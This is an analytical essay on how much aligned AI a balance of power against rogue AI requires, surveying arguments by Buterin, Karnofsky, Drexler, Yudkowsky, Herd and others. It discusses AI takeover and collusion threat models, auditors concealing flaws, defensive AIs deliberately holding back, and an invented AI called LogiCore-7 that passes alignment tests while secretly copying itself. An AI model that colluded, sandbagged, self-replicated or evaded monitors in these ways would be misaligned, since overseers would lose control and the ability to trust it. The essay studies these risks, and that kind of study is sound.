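# How much aligned AI a balance of power against rogue AI needs

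## The balance-of-power argument and the numbers it leaves out

According to the balance-of-power argument, no single AI system could seize control of the world, because many other AI systems of similar strength would stand in its way. The name comes from international relations, where it describes rival states that band together against any one of them that threatens to dominate the rest. If the argument is right, developers need to make only enough AI systems safe, not all of them, but its supporters seldom give a number for how many are enough.

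An AI system is aligned if its makers mean it to act for the people it serves and it normally does so. An accountant who pays only the bills her client asked her to pay is aligned with the client even if she makes arithmetic mistakes, because alignment concerns what she is trying to do. A rogue AI is a system that seeks power or resources against the wishes of the people responsible for it.

The founders of OpenAI made an early version of the argument in 2015, when the journalist Steven Levy interviewed Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Greg Brockman. Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes Altman comparing AI systems with people. He said humanity keeps its villains in check because most humans are good, and in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought this far likelier than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

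A decade later Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the argument more concrete in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned AI systems wipe out humanity with engineered diseases. Buterin reasoned that if the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest will by then be able to equip buildings with sensors, lamps and filters that protect the people inside.

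### The argument in steps

Most versions run to a sentence or two. Laid out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. Many AI systems of roughly similar strength will exist at once, in the hands of many different owners.
2. Most of those systems will oppose an AI that goes rogue.
3. The systems that oppose it will together have more capacity than it has.
4. So they will stop the rogue AI, or it will foresee that they would and will not try.

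Step 1 describes a multipolar world, where there are many AI systems and developers and none can overpower the rest alone. Whether the world stays multipolar depends partly on how AI grows. Buterin explained in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that steady exponential growth preserves the existing ratios of power. A system that is a tenth stronger than its nearest rival will still be a tenth stronger after both have doubled. If growth itself speeds up as systems get stronger, a small lead widens, and in the worst case one developer happens to make a sudden leap and uses it to make all the later leaps first.

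Supporters can give two reasons why the other systems would oppose a rogue one. The first is that those systems are aligned, and the people they serve do not want a takeover. The second is self-interest, which requires no alignment. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* makes the general point that entrenched interests will oppose a process that threatens them. An AI with strange aims might likewise resist a takeover that would leave it worse off.

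Self-interest can also lead AIs to collude against humans. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky briefly answers the balance-of-power objection. He thinks that if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, the balance doesn't help, and the outcome depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. Eric Drexler, in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, objects that takeover stories typically take such collusion for granted. He asks what conditions would make it a losing strategy, and argues that people can readily avoid it among systems that only answer questions. Neither position settles what self-interested systems that act on their own would do, so it seems prudent to count only aligned AIs as defenders and treat any other help as a bonus.

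Deterrence is the less reliable of the two outcomes in the last step. It works only on an AI that judges its chances correctly and has something to lose by trying. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an analysis posted on an effective-altruism forum, lists reasons why a rogue AI might attack against bad odds. The AI may expect its developers to shut it down or delete it anyway, so that even a slim chance of success is better than not trying. It may also be overconfident, or understand its situation too poorly to see that it will fail. The defenders therefore cannot rely on deterrence and must be able to defeat an attack.

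### What "most" and "more" leave open

In the balance-of-power argument, most AI systems will oppose a rogue AI and together they will outmatch it. Whether this is true depends on four things the argument usually leaves out: how much of the world's AI is aligned, how reliably the aligned systems act, how much defence it takes to stop a given attack, and whether defenders tend to fail at the same time.

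The aligned share is the fraction of the world's total AI capacity that belongs to aligned systems. Capacity is the amount of AI work a group of systems can bring to a contest, counting both their computing power and how capable they are. "Most AIs are aligned" sounds like a claim about the number of systems, which is a poor guide to who would prevail. Nine of ten shareholders can lose a vote if the tenth owns 60 per cent of the stock. The argument depends on the required share, the smallest aligned share at which the defence still works, and on the margin between it and the actual share. Nobody is in a good position to state the actual share. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, notes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that people who dismiss the danger cannot offer a method that demonstrably controls even current advanced systems.

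Reliability is the probability that a nominally aligned system does its defensive part when a real attack comes. If seven of a volunteer fire brigade's ten members turn out when the siren goes, its reliability is seven in ten. Like the absent volunteers, an AI defender can fail to act without any ill will. It may be offline, mistake the attacker for an ally, or lack permission to act. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* examines the legal forms a defensive AI could take and finds limits in them. A private security AI might have few lawful options beyond its client's own servers. A police AI could act only on its own state's territory, and only after somebody had broken a law. A rogue AI has no such restrictions, so a defender that obeys the law may have to stand aside when it is needed.

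Reliability is also hard to measure. AI systems may behave as intended while humans are in charge, and people cannot run a clean test of how they would behave with a real opportunity to take over. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares this to the problem King Lear faced when he had to decide how much power to give each daughter before he could see what she would do with it.

The next number is the attack-defence ratio, which is how many units of defending capacity it takes to stop one unit of attacking capacity. A burglar has to force only one window, while a householder with twelve windows has to secure them all. If securing a window takes as much effort as forcing one, the ratio is twelve. Nine defenders, each as strong as the attacker, would then easily satisfy step 3 but still lose. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* gives the simpler example that explosions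 are harder to stop than to set off.

The ratio can also favour the defenders. They may have lawful access to money and staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, none of which a rogue AI can count on. Buterin hopes filters will give defenders an advantage, since one filter in a building works against many different germs. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* rates biology as strongly favouring the attacker at present, though it calls its ratings speculative. The two views are compatible if the filters have yet to be built, because the ratio shifts with preparation, as well as differing from field to field.

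A single average figure can therefore mislead. The same analysis includes a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if attackers can win in just one field and winning there is enough for a takeover. This is closer to a definition than a theorem, but it exposes a gap in step 3. The defenders may have far more combined capacity than the rogue AI but have most of it in fields where no one is attacking.

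### Nine honest guards

Whether defenders fail together is the easiest of the four to overlook. Suppose, for example, that a museum has ten people on duty at night, nine honest guards and a thief. Each guard is as strong as the thief and wants to protect the paintings, and any two guards could hold him down. By the balance-of-power argument, the paintings are safe.

However, all nine guards trained at the same school, which wrongly taught them to let through anyone who wears a restorer's coat and carries a signed work order. The thief knows this rule, so he puts on a coat, signs an order and walks out past all nine guards, each of whom reads the order and lets him through. The theft succeeds even though nine of the ten were honest and none of those nine had taken a bribe or fallen asleep.

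Hiring ninety more graduates of that school would raise the honest share of guards from nine in ten to ninety-nine in a hundred but would not save any paintings, while hiring two guards from elsewhere might. The museum's director could easily have missed this. If the school's graduates handle nine situations out of ten correctly, each guard looks 90 per cent reliable, and a director who treated the nine honest guards' failures as independent would put the chance of all of them failing on the same night at one in a billion. But they all fail in the same situations, so the chance is one in ten on a random night, and higher if a thief who knows the rule chooses the night.

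The school might also have taught its students to obey anyone who gives a certain password. The thief would then gain nine accomplices who were honest until they heard it. This is worse than having guards stand aside, because each time a guard changes sides, the museum loses a guard and the thief gains one.

For AI systems, the closest thing to the school is a lineage, meaning all the copies and close descendants of one model. They share training or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Supermarket bananas are similar. Nearly all of them are Cavendish, a variety that growers clone, so a fungus that can kill one plant can kill the rest. Failures are correlated when they tend to occur together because of a common cause, and independent when one system's failure makes another's no more likely. Copies of a single model will tend to make the same mistake when given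 the same deceptive input.

The number of AIs in the world is therefore a poor guide to how many separate chances the defence has. Karnofsky, drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, estimated in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. All of those copies would share one lineage. Adding companies would help less than one might hope, the researcher Abram Demski argued in a comment on Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), because even hundreds or thousands of leading developers would all be training with similar methods on similar data.

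People on both sides make assumptions about how alike the AIs are. Sergey's *LessDoom* criticises *AI 2027* for assuming that all the AIs are identical copies that share a memory and a goal. At the opposite extreme, *“Redundant” AI alignment*, by the blogger quevivasbien, models a group of AIs that rein in any member that turns on humanity, and draws each one's capability independently of the others'. The real world presumably lies somewhere between the two. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Karnofsky suggests making the AIs that check one another different enough that they would find it difficult to coordinate.

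### When the defence holds

The defence holds if no AI or group of AIs takes control from humans. Karnofsky uses "defeat" for the opposite outcome, in which AIs gain control of the world and determine what happens in it instead of humans. Defeat could involve killing people, but confining them so that they cannot interfere would also count.

A balance of power among a "group of AIs" may not protect humans, because several rogue AIs could keep one another in check for centuries while humans had no say in anything. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden suggested that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably be able and motivated to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils.

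In that exchange, Kokotajlo granted that countermeasures like Buterin's could prevent a knockout blow, a single surprise attack that finishes humanity off, but he doubted that they would keep the AIs from winning the war that followed. By the definition above, people who survive the first attack but lose the war have still lost control.

In another respect the standard is lenient, because a defence can hold without preventing all harm. Buterin wrote, in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, that there is value in meeting a bar much lower than a "clean victory for humans". *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* describes a "blitz" in which a rogue AI of limited foresight attacks power grids, banks and communications, or tries to blackmail its way to resources. If people contain such an attack and stay in charge, the defence has held, no matter how many people were hurt. Such a defence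 could still leave a world with frequent thefts and blackouts, and some disasters.

The definition excludes one kind of takeover. According to the same analysis, some owners may want their AI to seize power, perhaps because they believe it would run the world better than people do. Such an AI is not rogue while it carries out its owner's wishes, and if the owner stays in command afterwards, control has passed to another person.

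## Positions on how much alignment is enough

Writers who disagree about the balance of power often disagree about how much alignment it needs, without saying so. Some think that no individual AI has to be trustworthy, and others that a million AIs would be no safer than one until somebody solves alignment. Each view depends on assumptions, which can usually be inferred, about the share of AI that is aligned, the reliability of the defenders, the attack-defence ratio and the correlation between failures.

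### Checks among AIs that nobody trusts

The least demanding position is that the aligned share could be zero. Karnofsky gave a cautious version of it on Cold Takes, under the heading "AI checks and balances". If people worry that AI systems will notice security holes in software and keep quiet about them until they can use them, developers could train other systems, which need not care about people, to do nothing but find and patch such holes. Karnofsky thinks these systems would be less likely to hoard what they find, because in training they would earn more reward for revealing a hole than for almost anything else they could do. If several of them compete, and each scores well only by finding a hole that the others missed, a system that keeps one secret risks a competitor reporting it first.

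He would also have AIs audit one another. One system learns to give answers that people rate highly, while its auditor learns to find convincing arguments that a highly rated answer is misleading. To lie undetected, the first system would have to fool an auditor about as clever as itself, which may be harder to learn than fooling a person.

Drexler is more confident. On AI Prospects, he proposes splitting up any large job so that no AI is in charge of all of it. Some systems compete to propose plans and others look for faults in them. People choose among the plans, with AI advice. Specialised agents then carry out small steps within a budget and schedule while separate systems monitor them. A successful deception would require many of these systems to collude, so Drexler lists conditions that make collusion difficult: many participants with different histories and conflicting objectives,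 who can communicate only through narrow channels, make one-off decisions and know little about the wider situation. Similarly, forty builders who each submit one sealed bid without knowing who the others are would find it much harder to rig the bidding than three builders who have lunch together every week.

The required share depends most on the condition that collusion fails unless every system takes part. A single informer is enough to expose a plot, whereas defenders in a fight need enough capacity to win. If ten critics each had only a 30 per cent chance of reporting a deceptive plan, and their failures were independent, the chance of all ten staying silent would be under 3 per cent. If they all had the same blind spot, it would be 70 per cent. The position therefore allows for a low aligned share and unreliable critics, but not for critics whose failures are highly correlated. Drexler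 thinks developers would choose diverse critics anyway, because they catch more bad answers. He may be right, but running ten copies of one model is presumably cheaper than training ten different ones.

Karnofsky sees two ways that checks and balances among AIs could fail. The AIs might coordinate, for instance if an AI auditor could best pursue its own aims by keeping quiet about the worst problems it found. Or the AIs' arguments with each other might become too hard for people to judge, as if an eight-year-old had to decide whether one adult was right to accuse another of lying.

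The refereeing problem is less serious if checking work is much easier than doing it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) argued in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that any AI plan powerful enough to protect the world would exploit facts its human checkers did not know. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that checking is much easier than creating in almost every field of research and development. They could both be right about different tasks. It is easier to test whether a patch closes a security hole than whether a plan to reorganise a country's defences contains a trap.

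A bigger limitation, when the threat is a rogue AI, is that Drexler's conditions hold only where operators control what each system sees and which others it can talk to. A rogue AI running on stolen servers is outside their control. Drexler acknowledges that some people will deploy dangerous AI through malice or incompetence, however carefully others design theirs, and concludes that lasting safety requires a stable defence. He would use untrusted AIs to help plan it through simulated war games, in which some systems would search for ways to seize power by force and competing systems would search for ways to stop them. Their advice might be excellent, but somebody would still have to build the defence and make it strong enough.

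### Good AI that roughly matches bad AI

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, is known for the view that "good AI" will stop "bad AI". Otto Barten and Sammy Martin borrow his terms in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, but doubt that the law would let good AI do this. If good AI only has to match bad AI, about half of all AI must be aligned. Half is enough only if one unit of defence can stop one unit of attack, nearly all the defenders do their part, and they don't fail together. If the two sides are evenly matched but only seven in ten defenders act, the defenders will lose unless defending is easier than attacking.

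Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo reposted with his own comments, amounts to a plan for making defence easier. Buterin complains that the leading AI in the scenario gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He goes through the main means of attack the scenario gives that AI.

Buterin's most detailed example is disease. He guesses that better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps could cut the spread of airborne infections fourfold. Telling people at once that they are infected might cut it another threefold, and strengthening the immune defences of the nose and lungs another 1.5-fold. An epidemic dies out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average, and he reckons that the combined eighteenfold cut would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. An engineered disease might be harder to stop. He would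 rely on devices that continually read the genetic sequences in the environment and raise an alarm at unfamiliar ones to guard against one that spreads quietly.

Buterin admits he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts. He argues that if only an attacker had a superintelligent bug-finder, they would find plenty of bugs. But if everyone had one, software companies would run it on their own code before release, leaving few serious bugs for attackers to find. To protect people against manipulation, he wants them to have loyal AI assistants that run on their own devices. A person facing an extremely persuasive AI would then have a slightly less capable one to analyse what it tells them.

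In all of these cases the defender can be somewhat weaker than the attacker, because the defender has prepared. Buterin's argument therefore works even if less than half of the world's AI capacity is aligned. But it requires that no developer get very far ahead of the rest, since he accepts that defence is unrealistic if one does.

He also prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that hunt wolves. Although he doesn't mention it, armour also largely avoids the problem of reliability. Someone has to install and maintain an air filter, but it works without recognising an attacker or deciding whose side it is on. Kokotajlo objects that armour is sometimes impractical. For example, societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot give everyone body armour.

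Buterin names three preconditions for his plan. Local authorities must run physical security, and the hostile AI must not control all of those authorities. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Each condition guards against correlated failure, in which one cause disables all the defenders together.

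#### How far behind a defender can be

Kokotajlo agrees that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare against any particular weapon. But he fears that defenders six months behind the attacker would lose, because the stronger AI would think of something they had not. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one had aligned AI. The researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, since both a takeover and the defences against it depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

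How much a lag in months affects the balance of power depends on how fast AI is growing. Suppose that a misaligned leader and an aligned rival own all the AI in the world, and that the rival always has the capacity the leader had six months earlier. If capacity doubles every year, the rival has about 71 per cent of the leader's capacity, so the aligned share is 41 per cent. If capacity doubles every month, the rival has one sixty-fourth of the leader's capacity, and the aligned share is below 2 per cent. Kokotajlo and Davidson may agree on more than it seems, because Kokotajlo was imagining an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, and Davidson was thinking about factories.

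Kokotajlo has two further reasons to doubt that an aligned rival would be close behind. He expects the leading companies to merge with their competitors or drive them out of business. He also expects alignment to take extra work, so that any company that does it will fall more than three months behind those that don't. If so, the aligned systems will tend to be the weaker ones. Kokotajlo considers this the worst arrangement, because he thinks it might be all right for less powerful AIs to be misaligned, but not the most powerful. On this view, two worlds with the same share of aligned AI could differ greatly in safety, depending on whether the aligned AIs were at the frontier or behind it.

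Davidson and Buterin drew opposite practical lessons. Davidson argued that if defenders don't have to be the strongest, a world where one laboratory solves alignment and the others fail is much less dangerous than it seems. He saw this as a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one, since a single project gives only one chance to get alignment right.

#### Defenders who hold back

Even rivals that seem to oppose the takeover might fail to help. Demski pointed out in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post that AIs would invent the defensive technology in this scenario. If the best AIs had all joined the takeover, they could do that work badly.

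Davidson suggested a way to catch them. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and have human experts separately draw up their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and the company could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubted that people would draw that conclusion. He imagined an AI company that made a show of funding all sorts of defensive projects but neglected the few that would stop a takeover. He thought people would disagree about whether the omissions were sinister, just as nobody today treats OpenAI's failure to adopt experts' favourite corporate reforms as proof of bad intent. Finnveden thought the comparison unfair, because a company has far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company whose whole staff distrusted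 the AI, but he expected the company's leaders to trust it.

If he is right, the reliability of AI defenders depends partly on how suspicious their owners are. Eli Lifland, another participant, thought learning how to test whether an AI is aligned was more important than learning how to build an aligned human-level AI.

Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, questioned the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked where one could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even the Covid pandemic had not led governments to shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous. These examples suggest that people are slow to deploy defences, even after a disaster, rather than that attackers have a technical advantage. A defence that nobody has deployed has a reliability of zero. Buterin partly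 agrees, admitting that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but he is counting on advanced AI to speed up the work.

### When widespread good AI falls short

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd supposes that developers solve alignment, in the sense that AIs follow their owners' orders. In his scenario, the number of owners grows until one of them orders an AI to hide, build automated factories (underground or far from Earth if necessary), use them to improve itself, and take over before anyone else does. Herd compares the owners' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do. The owners play only once, and their number keeps rising.

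In this story every AI is loyal to its owner, including the attacker, so a high share of aligned AI is no protection. But a rogue AI could use the same strategy, and aligned AIs would be at the same disadvantage, because they would have to detect and defeat a hidden arms build-up that could be anywhere. The attack-defence ratio may therefore be far above one.

One reader objected that Herd's assumptions conflict. If the first to attack wins, the first well-meaning group with such an AI could stop everyone else from building one, and the many dangerous AIs would never exist. Herd agreed that the same abilities serve both purposes, but he worried that decent people would be unwilling to cause the bloodshed and would leave the first move to somebody worse. If so, well-behaved AIs would be a less reliable defense, because the owners most likely to have them are the least likely to order them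 into a risky fight.

After the discussion, Herd concluded that people might survive, though not indefinitely, if only a handful of superintelligences existed and a few governments controlled them. He compared this to the nuclear standoff, which the world has so far survived with nine participants. He would therefore limit the number of independent owners, which is unusual among people who worry about a balance of power. Buterin would spread AI widely to create more defenders, but Herd fears this would also create more potential attackers. To settle the disagreement, they would have to show whether an extra owner is more likely to defend or attack.

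Herd notes that Steve Byrnes reached much the same view from a different argument. Byrnes's essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) concentrated on nearer dangers. It considered misaligned AIs that attack without restraint, mainly by provoking a full nuclear exchange, before people have secured their networks. An attacker that can set off other people's weapons needs little capacity of its own, which makes the attack-defence ratio very high. Herd finds this scenario less likely than his own, because he expects the first AIs to follow instructions and their owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

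Herd also cites Eli Tyre, who set out the conditions more systematically. The danger is greatest if conflict between AIs is decided by a technology that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that can be developed and deployed cheaply or quietly. Tyre thought this plausible because of adverse selection. An attacker who can choose between fifty technologies will choose the one hardest to defend against.

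#### Layers of defence

Barten and Martin are less pessimistic. They agree that defenders who obey the law are at a disadvantage, but hope that several imperfect layers of defence will together catch what any one layer would miss. They illustrate this with an invented AI called LogiCore-7, which works for a technology consortium and secretly aims to maximise its own control. It passes the alignment tests and begins copying itself into neighbouring systems, which it describes as a way to improve resilience.

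A separate security agency notices unusual encrypted traffic. Independent monitoring software detects that the AI is using too much computing power for its declared job. A third group of systems combines the two warnings for human officials, who cut LogiCore-7 off before it can go further.

The story's ending is invented, so it is not evidence that such a defence would work. The story is useful for its assumption that the monitors don't share the weaknesses of the tests LogiCore-7 passed. If they did, adding layers would help as little as adding museum guards who all trained at the same school. LogiCore-7 also attacks gradually and leaves traces, whereas Herd's attacker hides until it is ready.

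#### Whether defenders can make attacks harder

Buterin would presumably answer Herd that preparation can change the attack-defence ratio. Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect this. He thinks aligned AIs can make a takeover less likely without any dramatic intervention, partly by using up the "free energy" that a rogue AI could otherwise use to grow explosively. By "free energy" he means roughly the easy opportunities in the economy. If aligned AIs have already taken the profitable work and closed the obvious security holes, a rogue AI that arrives later has fewer ways to get rich quickly.

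Barten and Martin doubt that this would be enough. They argue that law-abiding AIs can occupy only lawful niches, which leaves theft, extortion and the black market to a rogue AI, and that a rogue AI may not need much of an economic foothold anyway. Their objection is strongest for extortion and fraud. Lawful work can remove some other illegal opportunities, for example by fixing a security hole before anyone uses it to break into a server.

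Herd, commenting on their post, thought such defences would work against AI of roughly human ability but not against AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level. On this view, they would improve safety for months or years, which could still be valuable if people used the time well. But the view also implies that the required share of aligned AI would rise as AI improved, until even 100 per cent might not be enough.

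### Many AIs, none of them aligned

Yudkowsky rejects the balance of power more completely. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another but not with people. An AI that can study another's code may be able to predict whether it will keep a bargain. People can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences, so they can't take part in these bargains.

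Yudkowsky thinks that using one AI to check another fails for the same reason. If a designer and its checker both have hidden aims, the designer can offer the checker a share of the gains for approving a dangerous design. Once AIs can make such deals reliably, he argues, any group of them can probably act as a single agent. This directly challenges Drexler, whose conditions are meant to prevent deals. The disagreement is partly about timing, since Yudkowsky says that human-level AIs couldn't bargain this way, and Drexler's arrangement might work until AIs can. Karnofsky worries that it would work for a while and then fail without anyone noticing as the AIs became more capable.

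The example of the twenty superintelligences covers only the case in which none is aligned, and in that case the kind of balance of power that Buterin wants could not exist. If five were aligned, they could bargain on behalf of people and might be strong enough to resist the other fifteen.

Yudkowsky has other reasons for thinking there would be no aligned AIs. He considers two approaches to alignment: building an AI that wants exactly what people want, and building one that accepts correction. He thinks neither is workable on the first attempt, and that there will be only one attempt. He also thinks a developer who notices that a system is dangerous and refuses to run it achieves little if a less careful competitor destroys the world two years later. In his view, a single failure is enough for disaster, and every developer is likely to fail for the same reason.

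Christiano accepts much of this. He thinks that an AI takeover could come as an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little chance of staying in control if extremely powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere. But he disputes the order of events. He expects that by the time an AI could decisively overpower humanity, slightly weaker AIs will already have either killed people in some less spectacular way or greatly advanced human research, including alignment research. He argues that these weaker AIs could hardly hide their abilities until the right moment, because developers keep training AIs to produce impressive results, which weeds out systems that hold back.

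If Christiano is right, people are more likely to have capable AIs to help them before the most dangerous ones arrive. But his argument doesn't show that enough of those AIs will be aligned. Training could produce the same hidden flaw in every model, even if AIs become stronger gradually. Whether misaligned AIs would ally with one another rather than with people is a separate dispute.

### What each position requires

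The table describes the kind of world in which each position would be correct. The entries are inferences from the arguments, since these writers don't state their assumptions in this form.

| Position | Aligned share | Reliability | Attack-defence ratio | Correlation of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Drexler: AIs can check one another | Can be zero inside a controlled system | Can be low, if one informer is enough | Matters little inside the system, but decisive against a rogue AI outside it | Must be low |
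| LeCun: good AI need only match bad AI | About half | Close to 1 | 1 or lower | Must be low |
| Buterin: prepared defenders can be somewhat weaker | Can be below half, if no developer gets far ahead | High, or unimportant where armour does the work | Below 1 after preparation | Must be low across countries and local defences |
| Herd and Byrnes: widespread good AI may fall short | Even a very high share may not be enough | Too low, because defenders hesitate or act late | Far above 1 in at least one field | Can be low, since one successful attack is enough |
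| Yudkowsky: numbers add nothing without alignment | Close to zero | Close to zero | Very high | Close to complete |

None of the arguments described here includes a percentage for the share of AI that must be aligned. Kokotajlo gives a lead in months, Herd refers to a handful of owners, and Yudkowsky uses twenty superintelligences as an illustration. Karnofsky gives percentages for the overall risk, and has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent.

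Agreeing on what share of AI capacity is aligned would not settle most of these disputes. Even if Buterin and Herd both accepted that nine-tenths of the world's AI capacity was aligned, Herd would still expect the first determined attacker to win. To change his mind, Buterin would have to show that the attacker could not prepare undetected, or that the defences would survive any attack it launched.

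## What the share is a share of

Even if Buterin and Herd agreed that nine-tenths of the world's AI was aligned, they might mean different things. They could be counting running copies, the chips those copies run on, the work the chips can do, or only the work that somebody could switch to defence on the day of an attack.

Suppose a world has a million running AI systems. Of these, 900,000 are aligned assistants that each run on one chip, and 100,000 are copies of a rogue model that each need three. The rogue model is also better, so it gets twice as much done per chip. When it attacks, all its copies take part, but half of the aligned assistants are doing work that their owners can't interrupt.

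| Way of counting | Aligned | Rogue | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 900,000 | 100,000 | 90% |
| Computing power, in chips | 900,000 | 300,000 | 75% |
| Computing power weighted by capability | 900,000 | 600,000 | 60% |
| Weighted capacity free to defend | 450,000 | 600,000 | 43% |

Every row describes the same systems. The headline "nine in ten AIs are aligned" would be true in this world, but the defenders would still be the weaker side.

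Copies are the least informative thing to count, because a developer can get more of them by running a smaller model on the same chips. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gets several hundred million copies, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, by dividing a fixed stock of computing power by what one copy needs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be a tenth as many.

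Chips are easier to compare. The research organisation Epoch AI counts them in "H100 equivalents", named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides each chip's top speed at a simple kind of arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100s. The unit is approximate because a chip's usefulness also depends on the job.

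The unit also ignores which model the chip is running. An H100 might be running the best model of 2026, a chatbot from 2023, or the recommender system that picks the next post in somebody's Instagram feed. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its AI computing power for recommender systems in mid-2025. These systems add a great deal to the chip count but cannot investigate a break-in, so a measure of capacity has to include capability.

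### Jobs that many weak systems can share

How much more a better model should count depends on whether weaker models can do the same job by working together. Ten people who can each lift 50 kilograms can carry a piano together, but ten people who can each jump a metre and a half can't clear a two-metre bar.

Much of defence consists of jobs that can be divided among many modest systems, such as installing known security patches on a million servers, reading their logs and testing water samples. Finding a new kind of attack depends more on how capable the best system is than on how many systems there are. Many jobs lie in between, because a weak system has a small chance of success rather than none. If each of 300 weak systems had a 1 per cent chance of finding a security hole, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one found it would be 95 per cent. If the hole were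 too hard for any of them to find, adding more systems of the same ability would not help.

Karnofsky describes two ways AIs could take over. In the usual story, a superintelligence invents weapons that nobody else could have devised, and it matters little how many weaker systems oppose it. In the other, AIs are only about as able as skilled humans and win by having more workers and resources. The number of aligned AIs matters much more in that story, and a large group of them would be a real obstacle.

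A simple formula covers the range by giving each chip a weight of $c^s$, where $c$ is the capability of the model running on it and $s$ is larger for jobs that reward the strongest system. In the invented world, $c$ is 1 for the aligned assistants and 2 for the rogue. With $s = 0$, only the number of chips matters and the aligned share is 75 per cent. The share falls to 60 per cent with $s = 1$, 27 per cent with $s = 3$ and 0.3 per cent with $s = 10$. No single value of $s$ is right for a whole conflict, and an attacker with the better model would look for jobs where $s$ is high.

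A rogue AI that came from a freely downloadable "open-weight" model would probably be behind the defenders' best models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones. A rogue AI that escaped from a leading company could be as good as any of the defenders' models, or better.

### Capacity that can join the defence

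The fall from 60 to 43 per cent in the table has nothing to do with the quality of the AIs. It comes from the difference between the nominal share, which is the aligned share of all capacity, and the usable share, which leaves out aligned capacity that cannot join the defence in time. If $a$ is the nominal share and owners can free a fraction $u$ of their aligned capacity, while the rogue uses all of its own, then

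$$\text{usable share} = \frac{ua}{ua + (1-a)}$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $u = 0.5$ this gives 43 per cent. Even a nominal share of 90 per cent falls to 47 per cent if owners can free only a tenth of their systems.

The most ordinary reason for a low $u$ is that the chips are already in use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and serving its products, which have around a billion users. Spare capacity is scarce elsewhere too. Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, and the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in 2026. Companies could stop research to free chips, perhaps within hours in an emergency. Dropping paying customers, some of which are hospitals and power companies, would be harder.

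Other systems are free but lack permission to act, like a private security AI that the law largely confines to its clients' servers. The defenders also may not know where the rogue is. Karnofsky imagines human allies renting or buying property for it, so that its headquarters would officially belong to people and be very hard for the authorities to detect.

Defenders may also not know who is attacking. *Infinite Potential*, a series of exercises by the American policy institute RAND, had participants play the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need, because the international response depended on it. Until defenders can identify the attacker, they can't use much of their aligned capacity against it.

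Reliability is a separate discount from usability, and it is easy to apply both to the same system by mistake. A bank's fraud-detection AI that can never leave the bank's network won't help elsewhere. That limit is known in advance, so the AI should come out of the usable share. Also counting it as unreliable makes the defence look weaker than it is. An example of a usable but unreliable system is a police AI that has permission to act but mistakes the attacker for an ally.

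The usable share also depends on how much warning the defenders get. If an attack takes an afternoon, they can use only what is already on duty. If it takes a year, they can rewrite contracts, pass laws and retrain models, which brings the usable share closer to the nominal one.

### Who holds the computing power

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of the chips they use. The company using the chips matters more for the aligned share, because alignment is a property of the model and that company chooses which model to run. The owner matters in an emergency, because it can cut off the machines.

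Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter.

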